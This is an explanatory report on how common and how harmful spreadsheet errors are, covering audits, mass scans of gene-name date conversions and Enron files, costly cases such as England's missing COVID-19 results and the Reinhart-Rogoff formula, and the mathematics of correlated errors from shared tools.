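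All but one of the 45 respondents had encountered spreadsheet errors. The most common kind was inaccurate data, which 76% mentioned, and 49% had seen errors caused by reusing an old spreadsheet. One large non-profit relied for several years on a faulty worksheet for calculating return on investment. This affected contracts worth about $10 million, though the loss may have been far smaller. The case shows how one error can do damage repeatedly without anybody making a new mistake. Some respondents also said that small errors repeated many times could add up to substantial losses.

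Several analysts were certain that their spreadsheets had no errors because they had used them successfully many times. Years of use would probably expose a formula that gave absurd results, but the non-profit had also used its worksheet for years.

The managers disagreed about how much harm errors do. Of the 44 whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences of errors for their organisation. Ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but weren't particularly worried, and nine didn't use them very directly for decisions. Most of the 45 managers could describe a case in which an error had led to a loss or a bad decision, and the researchers heard of managers who had lost their jobs over poor spreadsheet checking. But nobody suggested that bad decisions were nearly as common as bad spreadsheets.

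People who were less worried often relied on the "human in the loop", an experienced person who looks at the figures before acting on them. Of the 45 interviewees, 43 used what the researchers call a sniff test, a quick look at whether the bottom line seemed reasonable. The less worried managers thought this would catch any gross error, and that errors too small to notice would rarely change a decision or do much harm if they did. They also saw the spreadsheet as only one of several sources of information. One financial executive described quantitative analysis as the first 75% of a decision.

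This argument is sensible and probably explains why so many faulty spreadsheets do no visible damage, but sniff tests can miss large errors. One analyst found an error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of the presentation to the board. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which left out a significant part of the analysis, and the result had already passed many sniff tests.

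Sometimes there is also no decision for an experienced person to make. At a health insurer, the units for prescription pills changed and no longer matched those in a spreadsheet, which triggered automatic reimbursements that were too high. Some organisations also used spreadsheets to generate bills, and a manager who would question a strange investment proposal may never look at an individual bill.

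At least eight of the people interviewed said that important spreadsheets sometimes got less checking than ordinary ones. Executives did one-off analyses by themselves, confidential files had few possible reviewers, and urgent decisions left no time for review. This fits the Dartmouth researchers' impression that people don't take more care with more important spreadsheets, and it comes from people who knew how their organisations worked.

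In interviews, managers can report only the errors that somebody found. A manager who has never seen a serious error get past a sniff test may have good judgement or may not know about the failures. The charity's board would have sincerely told an interviewer that it had never approved a wrong budget.

### How harmful is a typical error?

Panko and the Dartmouth researchers agree that errors are common but disagree about how many of them audits miss and how worried people should be about a typical one.

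Panko argues that people greatly overestimate their ability to find errors. A single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of software code, which is why companies inspect code in teams. On this view, a student who inspects a large workbook alone for three hours will miss many errors, and a low error count mainly reflects a weak inspection. Panko also sees the feeling that "our spreadsheets are rarely materially incorrect" as part of this overconfidence.

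Powell and colleagues accept that audits, including their own, miss errors. They object to rough averages from studies that don't define an error or describe the files. In their 25 files, many errors changed nothing, changed little or affected parts of the spreadsheet that no longer mattered. The people who had built the spreadsheets often weren't surprised when they were shown the errors. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but said it gave the right answer, and others said the result was close enough. The researchers suggest that people may watch the important figures and correct errors there, leaving mostly unimportant errors for an auditor to find. They add that the builders could be mistaken about what was accurate enough.

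Other audits give some support to this milder view. In three large workbooks from an industrial firm, Clermont and colleagues found 1,832 error cells, but only 241 of them contained wrong numbers, and no results were so wrong that they might have seriously hurt the company. Even Panko's own interviews suggest that most spreadsheets aren't dangerously wrong. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two senior spreadsheet auditors independently told him that about 5% of spreadsheets had very serious errors, which one of them called "show stoppers". Neither auditor's estimate came from a systematic count.

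Panko's point about missed errors is strong for the 50-file audit but weaker for the 25-file study, in which two people inspected each spreadsheet. If each found 60% of the errors and their misses were independent, together they would find 84%, and the 117 known errors would imply a total of about 140. The real total is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other. Including the missed errors would raise the estimated harm of a typical error only if they were worse than the ones the auditors found.

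The Dartmouth researchers write that an audit can't reveal whether the author misunderstood the problem or whether people misused the finished model, and that such errors may be the most consequential. They also had no practical way to check most of the data, although inaccurate data was the error that managers mentioned most. Their measurements apply to errors that a careful outsider can see in a formula. Many of those do seem benign, but there is much less evidence either way about wrong assumptions or missing costs.

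Nobody in this dispute has measured the final losses. Powell and colleagues explain that researchers would have to follow a problem through an organisation, from when someone recognised it to the action people took, and then work out how much the spreadsheet contributed to a poor outcome. They call this an ambitious undertaking. It would be especially hard when a spreadsheet informs many small choices over several years, because there may be no single decision to examine.

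For diffuse harm, an impact below 10% isn't necessarily reassuring. The charity's total was only 8% too low.

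## Mass scans of files and errors built into the software

A computer program can search thousands of spreadsheets for a particular error if the error leaves a recognisable mark in the file. Unlike an audit, such a scan doesn't determine what each formula is for. It could find a date in a column of names, but it would miss the charity's =SUM(B2:B12), which is an ordinary formula. A scan therefore can't give an overall error rate. But it applies the same test to every file, so researchers can compare one year with the next. They also don't need volunteers to offer their spreadsheets.

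### How genes became dates

The error that files have been scanned for most thoroughly comes from genetics. Every gene has a short symbol, such as SEPT2 for septin 2. When someone types SEPT2 into an Excel cell, pastes it, or opens a text file containing it, Excel by default treats it as a date and shows 2-Sep. Similarly, MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar.

Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so if someone entered the gene symbol SEPT2 in 2016, Excel converted it to 2 September 2016 and stored it as 42615. If someone later formats the column as plain numbers, the cell shows 42615, and changing the format again doesn't restore the symbol. Even a reader who recognises the error can't always undo it, because the human genes MARCH1 and MARC1 both turn into 1 March.

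The charity manager's short range was her own slip, and another manager would probably have made a different one or none, but everyone who enters SEPT2 into an ordinary Excel cell gets the same wrong value. The cause is a shared default, a setting that users didn't choose. They can prevent the error by formatting the cells as text first, but only if they know about the problem.

Zeeberg and colleagues described the fault in a bioinformatics journal in 2004. By then researchers knew that Excel was likely to convert about 30 human gene and protein names, according to The Next Web (2021). But geneticists kept publishing converted names in supplementary files, the data tables that accompany a paper and that other scientists reuse.

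Peer reviewers could have caught many of these errors in under a minute, because sorting a column of gene names brings the converted ones to the top. In several files the errors were in the first few lines, which suggests that nobody had looked properly. Mark Ziemann, a biologist who has led much of the research on the problem, suspected that reviewers check supplements less carefully than the main article, according to Quartz's *Years of genomics research is riddled with errors*.

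### Two scans of the scientific literature

In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta scanned 35,175 Excel files published by 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their program treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five known gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and for numbers in scientific notation. They then opened every suspect file by hand and threw out ten false alarms. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one affected file.

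The study attracted a lot of publicity, and a second team, which included Ziemann, expected the errors to become less common. In *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), they scanned 166,139 open-access genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 30.9% of those with Excel gene lists (3,436 of 11,117).

| Year | Papers with Excel gene lists | Affected papers | Share affected |
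|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 936 | 282 | 30.1% |
| 2015 | 1,491 | 490 | 32.9% |
| 2016 | 1,579 | 471 | 29.8% |
| 2017 | 1,412 | 440 | 31.2% |
| 2018 | 1,653 | 464 | 28.1% |
| 2019 | 1,823 | 591 | 32.4% |
| 2020 | 2,223 | 698 | 31.4% |

The two headline figures, 20% and 31%, are not directly comparable because the second program also looked for five-digit numbers like 42615, which the first did not. These numbers made up 15.7% of the errors in a sample of 2,160 affected files. Leaving out the same proportion of affected papers would lower the 30.9% to about 26%, so the broader search explains a little under half of the gap.

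The rest of the difference could come from the wider range of journals or from a real increase. In *BMC Genomics*, which both teams scanned, the share rose from 20% to 25%, and the new scanner could account for most of that. In *PLOS ONE* it rose from 17% to 26%, which is more than the scanner alone could explain. If there was a real increase, most of it probably happened before 2014, because the share stayed flat after that.

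The share of papers affected stayed flat, and this is the most useful result because the same program checked every year's papers. The 2016 publicity made no visible difference to that share. The number of affected papers more than doubled because more researchers were publishing gene lists.

Both percentages are shares of papers with Excel gene lists, and a paper counts as affected if it has even one bad cell. The 3,436 affected papers the second team found were about 2% of all the articles it screened. The Verge reported the first result as "a fifth of genetic data in papers", which is far too high. The 987 affected files in the first scan contained 23,861 converted names, an average of about 24 per file, and a gene list can run to thousands of rows.

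Error rates seem to depend more on the gene lists than on how careful the researchers are. The share with errors was 39% for papers on mice and 31% for papers on humans, but only 9% for papers on chickens. This is probably because species differ in how many of their genes have names that look like dates. Rates were also higher in prestigious journals, with errors in 53% of the papers with gene lists in *Cell*. Abeysooriya and colleagues think this is because such papers come with more and longer lists, though they didn't test the idea.

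### Damaged files and scientific conclusions

Neither scan examined whether the errors had changed any paper's conclusions. Some conversions happen when researchers prepare a file for publication, which doesn't affect the results if the analysis is already finished. Other scientists have argued that the errors matter little to a paper's findings. Abeysooriya and colleagues reply that the errors are a symptom of relying on spreadsheets for large data files, where mistakes are silent and very hard to find, but they give no example of an error that affected a paper's findings.

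The clearer risk is to people who reuse the files. Biologists often run a pathway analysis, in which a program looks up a list of genes in a database to see which biological processes they affect or take part in. The program won't recognise 2-Sep, so that gene drops out of the analysis. Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022), in *Gene Updater*, checked what the vulnerable human genes do and found that cell division was among the processes most exposed. This shows where a gap would appear, but not that anyone has published a false result because of one.

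Some of the damage is permanent, or nearly so. Of the 987 files from the first scan, 166 had no other identifier, such as a position in the genome, from which a reader could work out the original gene names. Ziemann and colleagues also scanned a public repository where researchers share data, and found errors in 228 of the 574 Excel files with gene lists. A study that reuses many such files would keep losing the same few genes, so adding more files wouldn't necessarily fill the gap.

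### Renaming the genes and changing Excel

Geneticists acted before Microsoft did. By August 2020, the committee that standardises human gene names had renamed about 27 genes because Excel was converting gene names to dates. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, for example, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. The committee's coordinator, Elspeth Bruford, told The Verge that Microsoft had little incentive to change a feature that so many other people use. Automatic conversion works well for most users, who want a date when they type "2 Sep".

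Microsoft eventually added a way to turn off the conversion to dates. The first version, in 2022, let users stop some conversions, but Office Watch pointed out at the time that MARCH1 would still have become a date. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) dates the general release of an improved version to 19 October 2023, nineteen years after the first published description of the fault. This version has a checkbox that controls whether Excel converts combinations of letters and numbers to dates. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023), the setting doesn't work while the user is running macros, small programs that automate tasks in Excel.

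Excel still converts data by default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*. A researcher who has never heard of the problem has no reason to look for the setting that turns conversion off. The update that added this setting also added an optional warning when Excel converts data from a text file, which could help such researchers more than the setting does.

Other vendors also changed their defaults, sometimes for the worse. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged, while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft's office programs, converted them. By the 2021 study, Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not. A scientist who had switched to Google Sheets for safety would have lost that protection through no fault of their own.

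Renaming genes also has limits. Old datasets keep the old symbols, and Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 species and other groups of organisms. They also found AGO2 converted to 2 August, probably because of a language setting, since *agosto* is August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

There is little evidence on whether the repairs worked. Koh and colleagues checked files that 11 journals had published in June 2022, after the renaming, and found date errors in 28 of the 81 with gene symbols, or 35%. The comparable figure for 2020 in the larger scan was 23%. That looks like an increase, but the sample is small and 18 of the 28 bad files came from a single journal, *Nature Communications*. Ziemann had also begun publishing monthly reports from an automated scan, which, according to Koh and colleagues, found roughly 50 to 100 affected papers a month,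 compared with an average of 58 in 2020. There was no sign of a fall by mid-2022, although papers published then may have used data that researchers had prepared long before.

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for papers written since the October 2023 change. In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) call corrupted gene symbols "unfortunately common" in the public repository, but they give no new count, and the repository still holds files from before the change. The errors may well have become rarer in new papers.

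### What a scan of Enron's spreadsheets could see

Geneticists' data tables are an unusual use of Excel. The best-known scan of ordinary business files uses spreadsheets from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Investigators published its employees' emails and attachments, so the company had not selected its better spreadsheets for release. Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, analysed 15,770 of these spreadsheets, of which 9,120 contained formulas.

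Excel displays an error value when it can't compute a formula, such as #DIV/0! for division by zero or #REF! for a reference to a cell that no longer exists. Of the files with formulas, 2,205 (24%) contained at least one error value. Many of these values spread, since 59% of the distinct formulas that produced them fed into other cells.

This 24% measures something almost entirely different from the 94% found in field audits. The scan counted error values, and anyone who sees #REF! where a total should be knows that something is wrong. It could not detect wrong but plausible numbers because, as Hermans and Murphy-Hill acknowledge, they couldn't tell whether a formula was right without knowing what it was meant to do. Some of the error values may also be harmless. A template that divides by a figure nobody has entered yet will show #DIV/0! until someone enters it. The true share of Enron's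 files with a wrong result could therefore be higher or lower than 24%.

Finding the plausible errors required manual inspection. In *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, Schmitz and Jannach (2016) used a program to group related emails and different versions of the same file, then pick out pairs in which only a few formulas had changed. They inspected about 200 files and a few dozen email conversations by hand and found 28 errors that they were confident had produced wrong numbers. In one, an employee multiplied cell D4 by 1,500 instead of D10, which made the result too low. In another, a column left out the price of gas, and the corrected version included the note "Had to scale column M by the gas price!!!"

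Neither formula would have stood out in a scan for error values. The method can't give an error rate, because it finds only errors that somebody at Enron had already noticed and corrected.

### An update that broke copy and paste

On 8 September 2026 Microsoft released a security update that stopped many people from copying and pasting within Excel. The update affected the 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024 versions but not the subscription version, Microsoft 365 (Hellard, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday inadvertently takes down copy and paste in Excel*). Like the gene-name conversion, it gave many users the same fault at once through no choice of their own.

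A reader of a German technology blog reported the problem around noon the next day, according to Born's Tech and Windows World's *Microsoft Office* (2026), and others soon traced it to the update. Microsoft listed it as a known issue on 10 September, according to Office Watch's *Excel Copy and Paste Broken by Microsoft's Own Security Update* (2026).

Repair was slower. Microsoft released a partial fix for Excel 2016 on 16 September, but pasting could still fail in workbooks with conditional formatting, which changes a cell's appearance based on its value. By 20 September Microsoft had fully fixed some of the editions it sells to organisations, while ordinary copies of Office 2019, 2021 and 2024 still had the fault, according to Office Watch's *Excel Copy Paste Bug* (2026). Users could remove the update but would lose its security fixes. In October another update brought the problem back for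 some Excel 2016 users, and Microsoft had fixed it by 4 November, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft breaks copy and paste in Excel for the second month*.

Microsoft said that pasting "might fail silently", and Excel showed no error message. People noticed anyway because they were looking at the cell where the numbers should have appeared, but this works only if the cell was empty beforehand. If the charity's manager had pasted this year's repair costs over last year's, the old figures would have stayed there and looked plausible.

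Users reported the paste fault within a day, whereas a third of papers with gene lists still contained converted names 16 years after Zeeberg's description. This is partly because the conversions happened silently, and partly because Microsoft had a good reason to keep converting dates but none to keep a broken paste command. Because the conversions were silent, the 2004 warning had to reach every researcher separately, so it achieved little. Anyone whose paste failed could notice the fault without having read about it.

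A change to the language model behind Copilot could also affect many offices at once. If the new model misunderstood a common request and wrote formulas with believable results, the error would probably go unnoticed for about as long as the gene name errors did, rather than being caught as the paste fault was. A mass scan would help only if the wrong formulas shared a recognisable feature, like the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar in a column of genes.

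## Case reports of costly spreadsheet failures

Audits and scans find spreadsheet errors but rarely follow them as far as a loss. In case reports, investigators start from a loss or an embarrassment and trace it back to a spreadsheet. These reports show in detail how an error got through, but they cover only errors that somebody traced.

### Nearly 16,000 missing COVID-19 cases

In September 2020, laboratories in England were sending COVID-19 test results as text files to Public Health England, the government's public health agency. The agency's software copied the results into Excel templates, then loaded them into a system that NHS Test and Trace used. Its tracers contacted people who had tested positive, asked whom they had met, and told those contacts to stay at home.

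According to BBC News' *Excel* (2020), the agency's developers had picked an old Excel file format, XLS, which holds about 65,000 rows, compared with more than a million in the current one. Each test result took up several rows, so a template had room for about 1,400 cases, and the software left out the rest. In a letter to MPs that UK Parliament published, Dido Harding, the head of Test and Trace, denied that an old format was the cause. She wrote that some Excel files had failed to upload because they exceeded a size threshold. On either account, the test data had exceeded a limit in the software, and nobody noticed for about a week.

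Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports 15,841 missing cases from 25 September to 2 October. Staff identified the fault overnight on Friday 2 October and passed every case to the tracers by 1am. Most of the delays were short, because about three-quarters of the cases should have been reported in the last three days of that period. Everyone who tested positive got their result on time. The people at risk were their contacts, who didn't yet know they might be infected, and anyone those contacts then met.

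The tracers eventually reached 79% of the people whose cases had gone missing. They notified 76% of the contacts those people named, according to a second letter from Harding, which UK Parliament (2020) also published.

### Estimating the infections and deaths

After most spreadsheet errors, nobody can tell what would have happened without them. This error delayed some cases and not others, more or less by accident, which gave researchers a comparison. Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, treated it as a natural experiment, an event that assigns people or places to groups roughly at random.

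The two economists didn't have a list of where the people behind the missing cases lived, so they inferred it. For each of 315 local districts, they counted the positive results from tests taken between 20 and 27 September, and compared the number known on 2 October with the number known in mid-November. In a normal week nearly all of those results would have been in by 2 October, so they attributed the shortfall to the fault. This method found 7,242 late cases, less than half the official total, because they left out later tests, for which ordinary delays were harder to separate from delays caused by the fault.

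They then compared how infections changed in districts with many late cases per head and in districts with few. Suppose two towns of the same size each have 20 new infections a day in mid-September. One then has ten late cases and the other four. If the first goes on to average 26 infections a day and the second 22.4, the six extra late cases go with 3.6 extra infections a day, or 0.6 per late case. Over six weeks that is about 25 infections per late case, roughly the economists' main estimate. They also adjusted for lasting differences between districts, national changes from day to day, and how the epidemic had been developing in each district beforehand.

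The toll people usually quote comes from the first version of the paper, in 2020. Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* puts it at more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 deaths, and describes these as the most conservative estimates. The headline results of the published version are that properly traced cases were associated with 63% fewer later infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than the cases the system had missed.

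These estimates assume that chance decided which districts had more late cases. Harding wrote that the missing cases were spread in proportion to the level of the virus, and the health secretary called them "essentially evenly spread", according to City A.M.'s *Matt Hancock*. If that were exactly true, the districts with the most late cases per head would be those with the most virus, and they might have had more infections later anyway. The economists replied that late cases varied even between districts whose epidemics had looked alike. They matched 157 pairs of similar districts and got much the same result. They also counted late results the same way for other dates, when Excel was not dropping cases, and those counts did not predict a rise in infections.

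*Does Contact Tracing Work*, a Johns Hopkins review of the 2020 version, found this persuasive overall but noted that nobody had explained why the fault hit some areas harder. It also questioned the size of the effect, since each case had only about three contacts outside the household for the tracers to find. The 25 infections needn't all be among those contacts, who can infect others in turn. If each infected person infects 1.2 others and this takes five days, one extra infection grows to about 21 in six weeks. To reach 25, each late case would still have to cause more than one extra infection at the start, which is a lot for three contacts, some of whom the tracers would never have reached. Fetzer and Graeber themselves had advised against taking the size of the effect at face value.

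A second team, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), had the individual records. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, they compared 15,285 of the people whose cases had gone missing with 43,742 others who had tested positive at about the same time. Tracing typically finished six days after the test in the delayed group and three days after it in the comparison group. The team then followed each person's contacts and, if a contact became infected, that contact's own contacts, who were the most likely to suffer from the delay.

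In that group, 5.8% of people caught the virus after a delay and 5.7% without one. Hospital admissions were also similar, at 3.4% and 3.2%. But among people who lived in other households, 7.9% became infected after a delay and 5.9% without one. The delayed group included only 1,388 such people, so the gap amounts to about 28 extra infections. A smaller gap among the first round of contacts outside the household adds about 60. Even if each of these had led to 20 more infections within six weeks, the total would be under 2,000.

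Some harm could still be missing from the individual records. They cover only the contacts whom people named, and tracers completed contact tracing for only about half of those. Deaths were too rare to compare, with none among 6,045 people in the delayed group and three among 21,201 in the other. The backlog may also have slowed tracing for the comparison group, because both groups shared the same tracers. Nationally, the share of contacts reached within 24 hours fell from above 80% to just above 60% and took several weeks to recover. Several of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which succeeded Public Health England.

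The same agency commissioned *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 97 British studies. Only one, a natural experiment on this fault, studied contact tracing itself, so the review can't settle the disagreement.

The individual records make 125,000 infections hard to believe, but they don't show that the toll was close to zero. The conditions for measuring harm were unusually good, with a known error, a national database and a ready-made comparison group, yet the plausible number of deaths still ranges from almost none to many hundreds.

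### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared economic growth in 20 rich countries at different levels of government debt. They reported that growth averaged −0.1% in years when debt was above 90% of national income. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the 90% threshold to argue for spending cuts.

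Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. In April 2013, more than three years after the paper first appeared, he and his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a critique, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, which gave a corrected average of 2.2%.

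The spreadsheet mistake was the same kind as the charity manager's. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Of these, only Belgium had high-debt years in the data Reinhart and Rogoff used.

Herndon and his colleagues also objected to two choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when debt was high and growth was mostly good. They had also averaged growth across each country's high-debt years, then given every country equal weight. New Zealand's one remaining high-debt year, with growth of −7.6% (entered as −7.9%), therefore counted as much as Britain's 19, which averaged 2.4%.

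The critique reports each country's average, so it is possible to work out roughly what each correction does by itself:

| Correction | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | −0.1% |
| Include the five missing rows | 0.3% |
| Restore the excluded years | 1.4% |
| Weight by years instead of countries | 1.7% |
| All of these | 2.2% |

The Excel error therefore accounts for a small part of the difference. The other two corrections, adding New Zealand's other years and weighting by year, overlap because either one makes the country's one bad year matter much less.

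Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their other choices. They said they did not yet have reliable data for the missing years, and that equal weights stop a country with many years of high debt from dominating the average. The second point is reasonable, since 19 consecutive years in Britain aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence, but giving a single year one-seventh of the total weight is hard to defend. The corrected figures still show slower growth at high debt, 2.2% compared with 3.2% when debt was between 60% and 90% of national income, but they no longer show a sudden drop to below zero.

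It is much less clear whether the paper did any damage. Many of the politicians who cited it already wanted to cut spending, and nobody has shown that any government would have chosen differently if the paper had given the correct average.

### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives that its Chief Investment Office traded in London. The office measured risk using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January, while the office was over its limit, the bank approved a new model that cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million.

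The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand. One formula measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the difference between the new and old rates by their sum, but the model's author had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%, while the spreadsheet's formula gives 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk. It didn't work out how much of the fall from $132 million came from this error rather than from the new method.

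Staff found the mistake in May, when growing losses led the bank to re-examine the model after about three months of use. Before approving the model, the bank's reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error and had asked the office to automate it, but the office never finished.

The formula error removed one of many warnings about trades that people chose, and its share of the $6 billion loss is unknown. A US Senate subcommittee found in March 2013 that the office had broken its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers who were ignoring other warnings might well have ignored a correct value-at-risk figure too.

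### Britain's cancelled rail franchise

In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run trains on the West Coast main line. FirstGroup had promised larger payments to the government, many of them late in the contract, so the department wanted a guarantee in case the company gave up early. Officials calculated how much to ask for using a spreadsheet model that estimated how weak economic growth would affect each bidder's revenue.

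The model's results were in constant prices, with inflation taken out. Officials treated them as ordinary cash amounts, which made the guarantees too small for a contract lasting more than a decade. The mistake came from misreading the units, not from a wrong formula.

Virgin went to court over the decision. Officials found the flaws while preparing the government's defence, and the transport secretary cancelled the competition in October. The department refunded the bidders' costs of about £40 million, and a parliamentary committee later put the total cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

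An official inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw, the head of an energy company, put much of the blame on the department's management, citing unclear responsibilities and weak senior oversight. Officials had also set the guarantees at their own discretion instead of following the method they had described to bidders, which would have been unlawful even if they had corrected for inflation. The affair led to government-wide rules for checking such models.

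### The Afghan data leak

A spreadsheet can also do harm when every number in it is right. In February 2022 an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to contacts who were helping to verify Afghans' applications to move to Britain. Many of the applicants had worked with British forces and feared reprisals from the Taliban. The official believed the file covered about 150 applications, but it also contained hidden data. In all, it held details of nearly 19,000 applicants and, in some cases, their relatives.

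The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, 18 months after it happened, when somebody posted extracts in a Facebook group and people who had seen them raised the alarm. It obtained a court order that barred the press from reporting the leak or the order itself. The government then set up a secret relocation scheme. The public learned of the leak and the scheme only in July 2025, when a judge lifted the order.

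The government expected the scheme to cost about £850 million, but the National Audit Office later doubted that the ministry's records were good enough to confirm that figure. The harm to people is even harder to establish. Paul Rimmer, a retired official who reviewed the case for the government, concluded that appearing in the file was unlikely to add much to the danger a person already faced. Some affected Afghans have reported that relatives or colleagues were killed, though nobody has established which deaths, if any, resulted from the leak.

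The sender needed to see everything in the file, or to send the 150 rows in a new file. A formula check would not have helped.

### British Columbia's gas revenues

The largest case to come to light in 2026 was in the Canadian province of British Columbia. On 1 September officials confirmed that the province had overstated its expected natural gas revenues by C$1.46 billion over five years, CTV News reported. The main mistake was a formula that staff had applied across a spreadsheet to prices from private forecasters. It converted US dollars to Canadian dollars, but some of the prices were already in Canadian dollars. This raised the forecast price for the current year by 44 cents a gigajoule. A mistake in converting units of energy and two uses of the previous year's data had smaller effects.

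The corrections cut expected revenue for the current fiscal year from C$1.297 billion to C$991 million. The forecasts didn't affect how much gas companies paid, so the province didn't lose this money. But it had counted on the money in its budget, and it was redesigning its gas royalties at the same time.

The errors stood from the February budget until July. In June, First Nations in the gas-producing region told officials that they suspected a mistake in how the province accounted for processing and transport costs. Officials concluded that those costs were right, but came across the conversion errors while checking.

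Money.ca's *BC government admits budget error of nearly $1.5-billion for natural gas royalties* (2026) reports two objections to that explanation. The economist Nancy Olewiler thinks the province did fail to subtract the costs and overstated its revenue by about C$500 million a year, compared with the official C$292 million. An anonymous industry source argued that a currency error couldn't be the cause because most of the forecasts were already in Canadian dollars. That objection is weak, since the minister said the error was converting Canadian dollars a second time. Olewiler's is more serious, and the published explanations don't resolve it.

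### Who found the errors

| Case | Time until discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | About a week | Unclear; agency staff found it |
| Debt and growth | Over three years | A student tried to reproduce the result |
| JPMorgan | About three months | Losses led the bank to re-examine the model |
| Rail franchise | Weeks after the award | A losing bidder went to court |
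| Afghan data | 18 months | Extracts appeared on Facebook |
| Gas revenues | About five months | First Nations asked about a different suspected error |

No routine check is known to have caught any of these errors. Public Health England's may be an exception, but the statistician Sheila Bird complained at the time, in comments to the Science Media Centre, that the agency had not explained how it noticed the fault. In three of the other cases, insiders found the mistake only after a loss, a lawsuit or a complaint gave them a reason to doubt the result, and then they found it fairly quickly.

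A collection of disasters consists almost entirely of errors that routine checks missed, because there is no inquiry or newspaper story when a colleague catches a wrong formula before a budget goes out. These cases therefore don't show that routine checks are ineffective. The table does show that outsiders can help when they have a reason to object and some way of getting an answer. Herndon had the original file, and Virgin could go to court, but the charity's tenants had no reason to ask for the spreadsheet when their roof leaked.

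### What collected horror stories cannot show

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, an association of researchers and practitioners, keeps a public list of "horror stories" like these. The list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many important spreadsheets are in use or how many equally bad cases were never listed. If the list gains ten cases a year, the yearly rate of listed cases would be one per million spreadsheets if ten million important ones are in use, and one per hundred million if a billion are.

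The cases also cannot show which habits are dangerous. JPMorgan's staff copied and pasted between spreadsheets before a huge loss, but people do the same in offices where nothing goes wrong. To find out whether the habit raises the risk, researchers would need to know how common it is among spreadsheets that caused no trouble.

Failures also have to become public to be included here. Five of the six cases above involve a government or published research, where MPs, courts, journalists or other researchers can demand answers, and JPMorgan's loss was too large to hide. A private firm that finds a bad formula can usually correct it and tell nobody. Even a government can keep a case quiet for a time, as the Afghan leak shows. Large losses also attract more attention than small ones, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical error. In the Dartmouth audits, the typical error changed a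 result by little or nothing.

The label "spreadsheet error" can also mislead. It gives reporters a simple story, and an organisation may prefer it to an account of who ignored which warning. Even with correct spreadsheets, JPMorgan's traders would have held dangerous positions and the transport department would have treated its bidders inconsistently. Adding up the headline losses from such cases would blame spreadsheets for billions in losses caused mostly by bad management.

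But the collection understates diffuse harm, because a loss as small as the charity's would never enter it, even if ten thousand other charities had made the same mistake.

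## How shared tools make errors correlated

Suppose a thousand offices each prepare a monthly budget, and each budget has a 1% chance of containing an error. On average, ten budgets a month will be wrong. If the offices make their mistakes independently, the number will be between four and sixteen in about 19 months out of 20. If they all rely on a tool that occasionally fails, the average can still be ten, but many months may have no wrong budgets and a few may have more than a hundred.

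### The mathematics of a bad month

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together, on the same cases or in the same direction, because they share a cause. The correlation between two offices' errors, r, is 0 if an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always go wrong together. For N offices that each have a chance p of an error, with the same r between every pair, the variance of the number of errors is:

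variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

Each office has either 0 or 1 errors, with a variance of p(1 − p), so the total number of errors across N independent offices has a variance of N times p(1 − p). If the errors are correlated, each office adds a further r times p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other offices, which gives the second term in the brackets. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically is from its average. For the thousand offices, it is about 3 if the errors are independent. If r is 0.1, the bracket comes to 100.9 and the standard deviation is about 32.

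The expected number of errors stays at ten because it depends only on N and p. These numbers would arise if a tool worked perfectly in ten months out of eleven and in the other month, perhaps after a bad update, gave each office an 11% chance of a wrong figure. About 110 offices would be wrong at once in that month. An auditor who inspected all thousand offices in an ordinary month would find no errors and might reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that the tool was safe.

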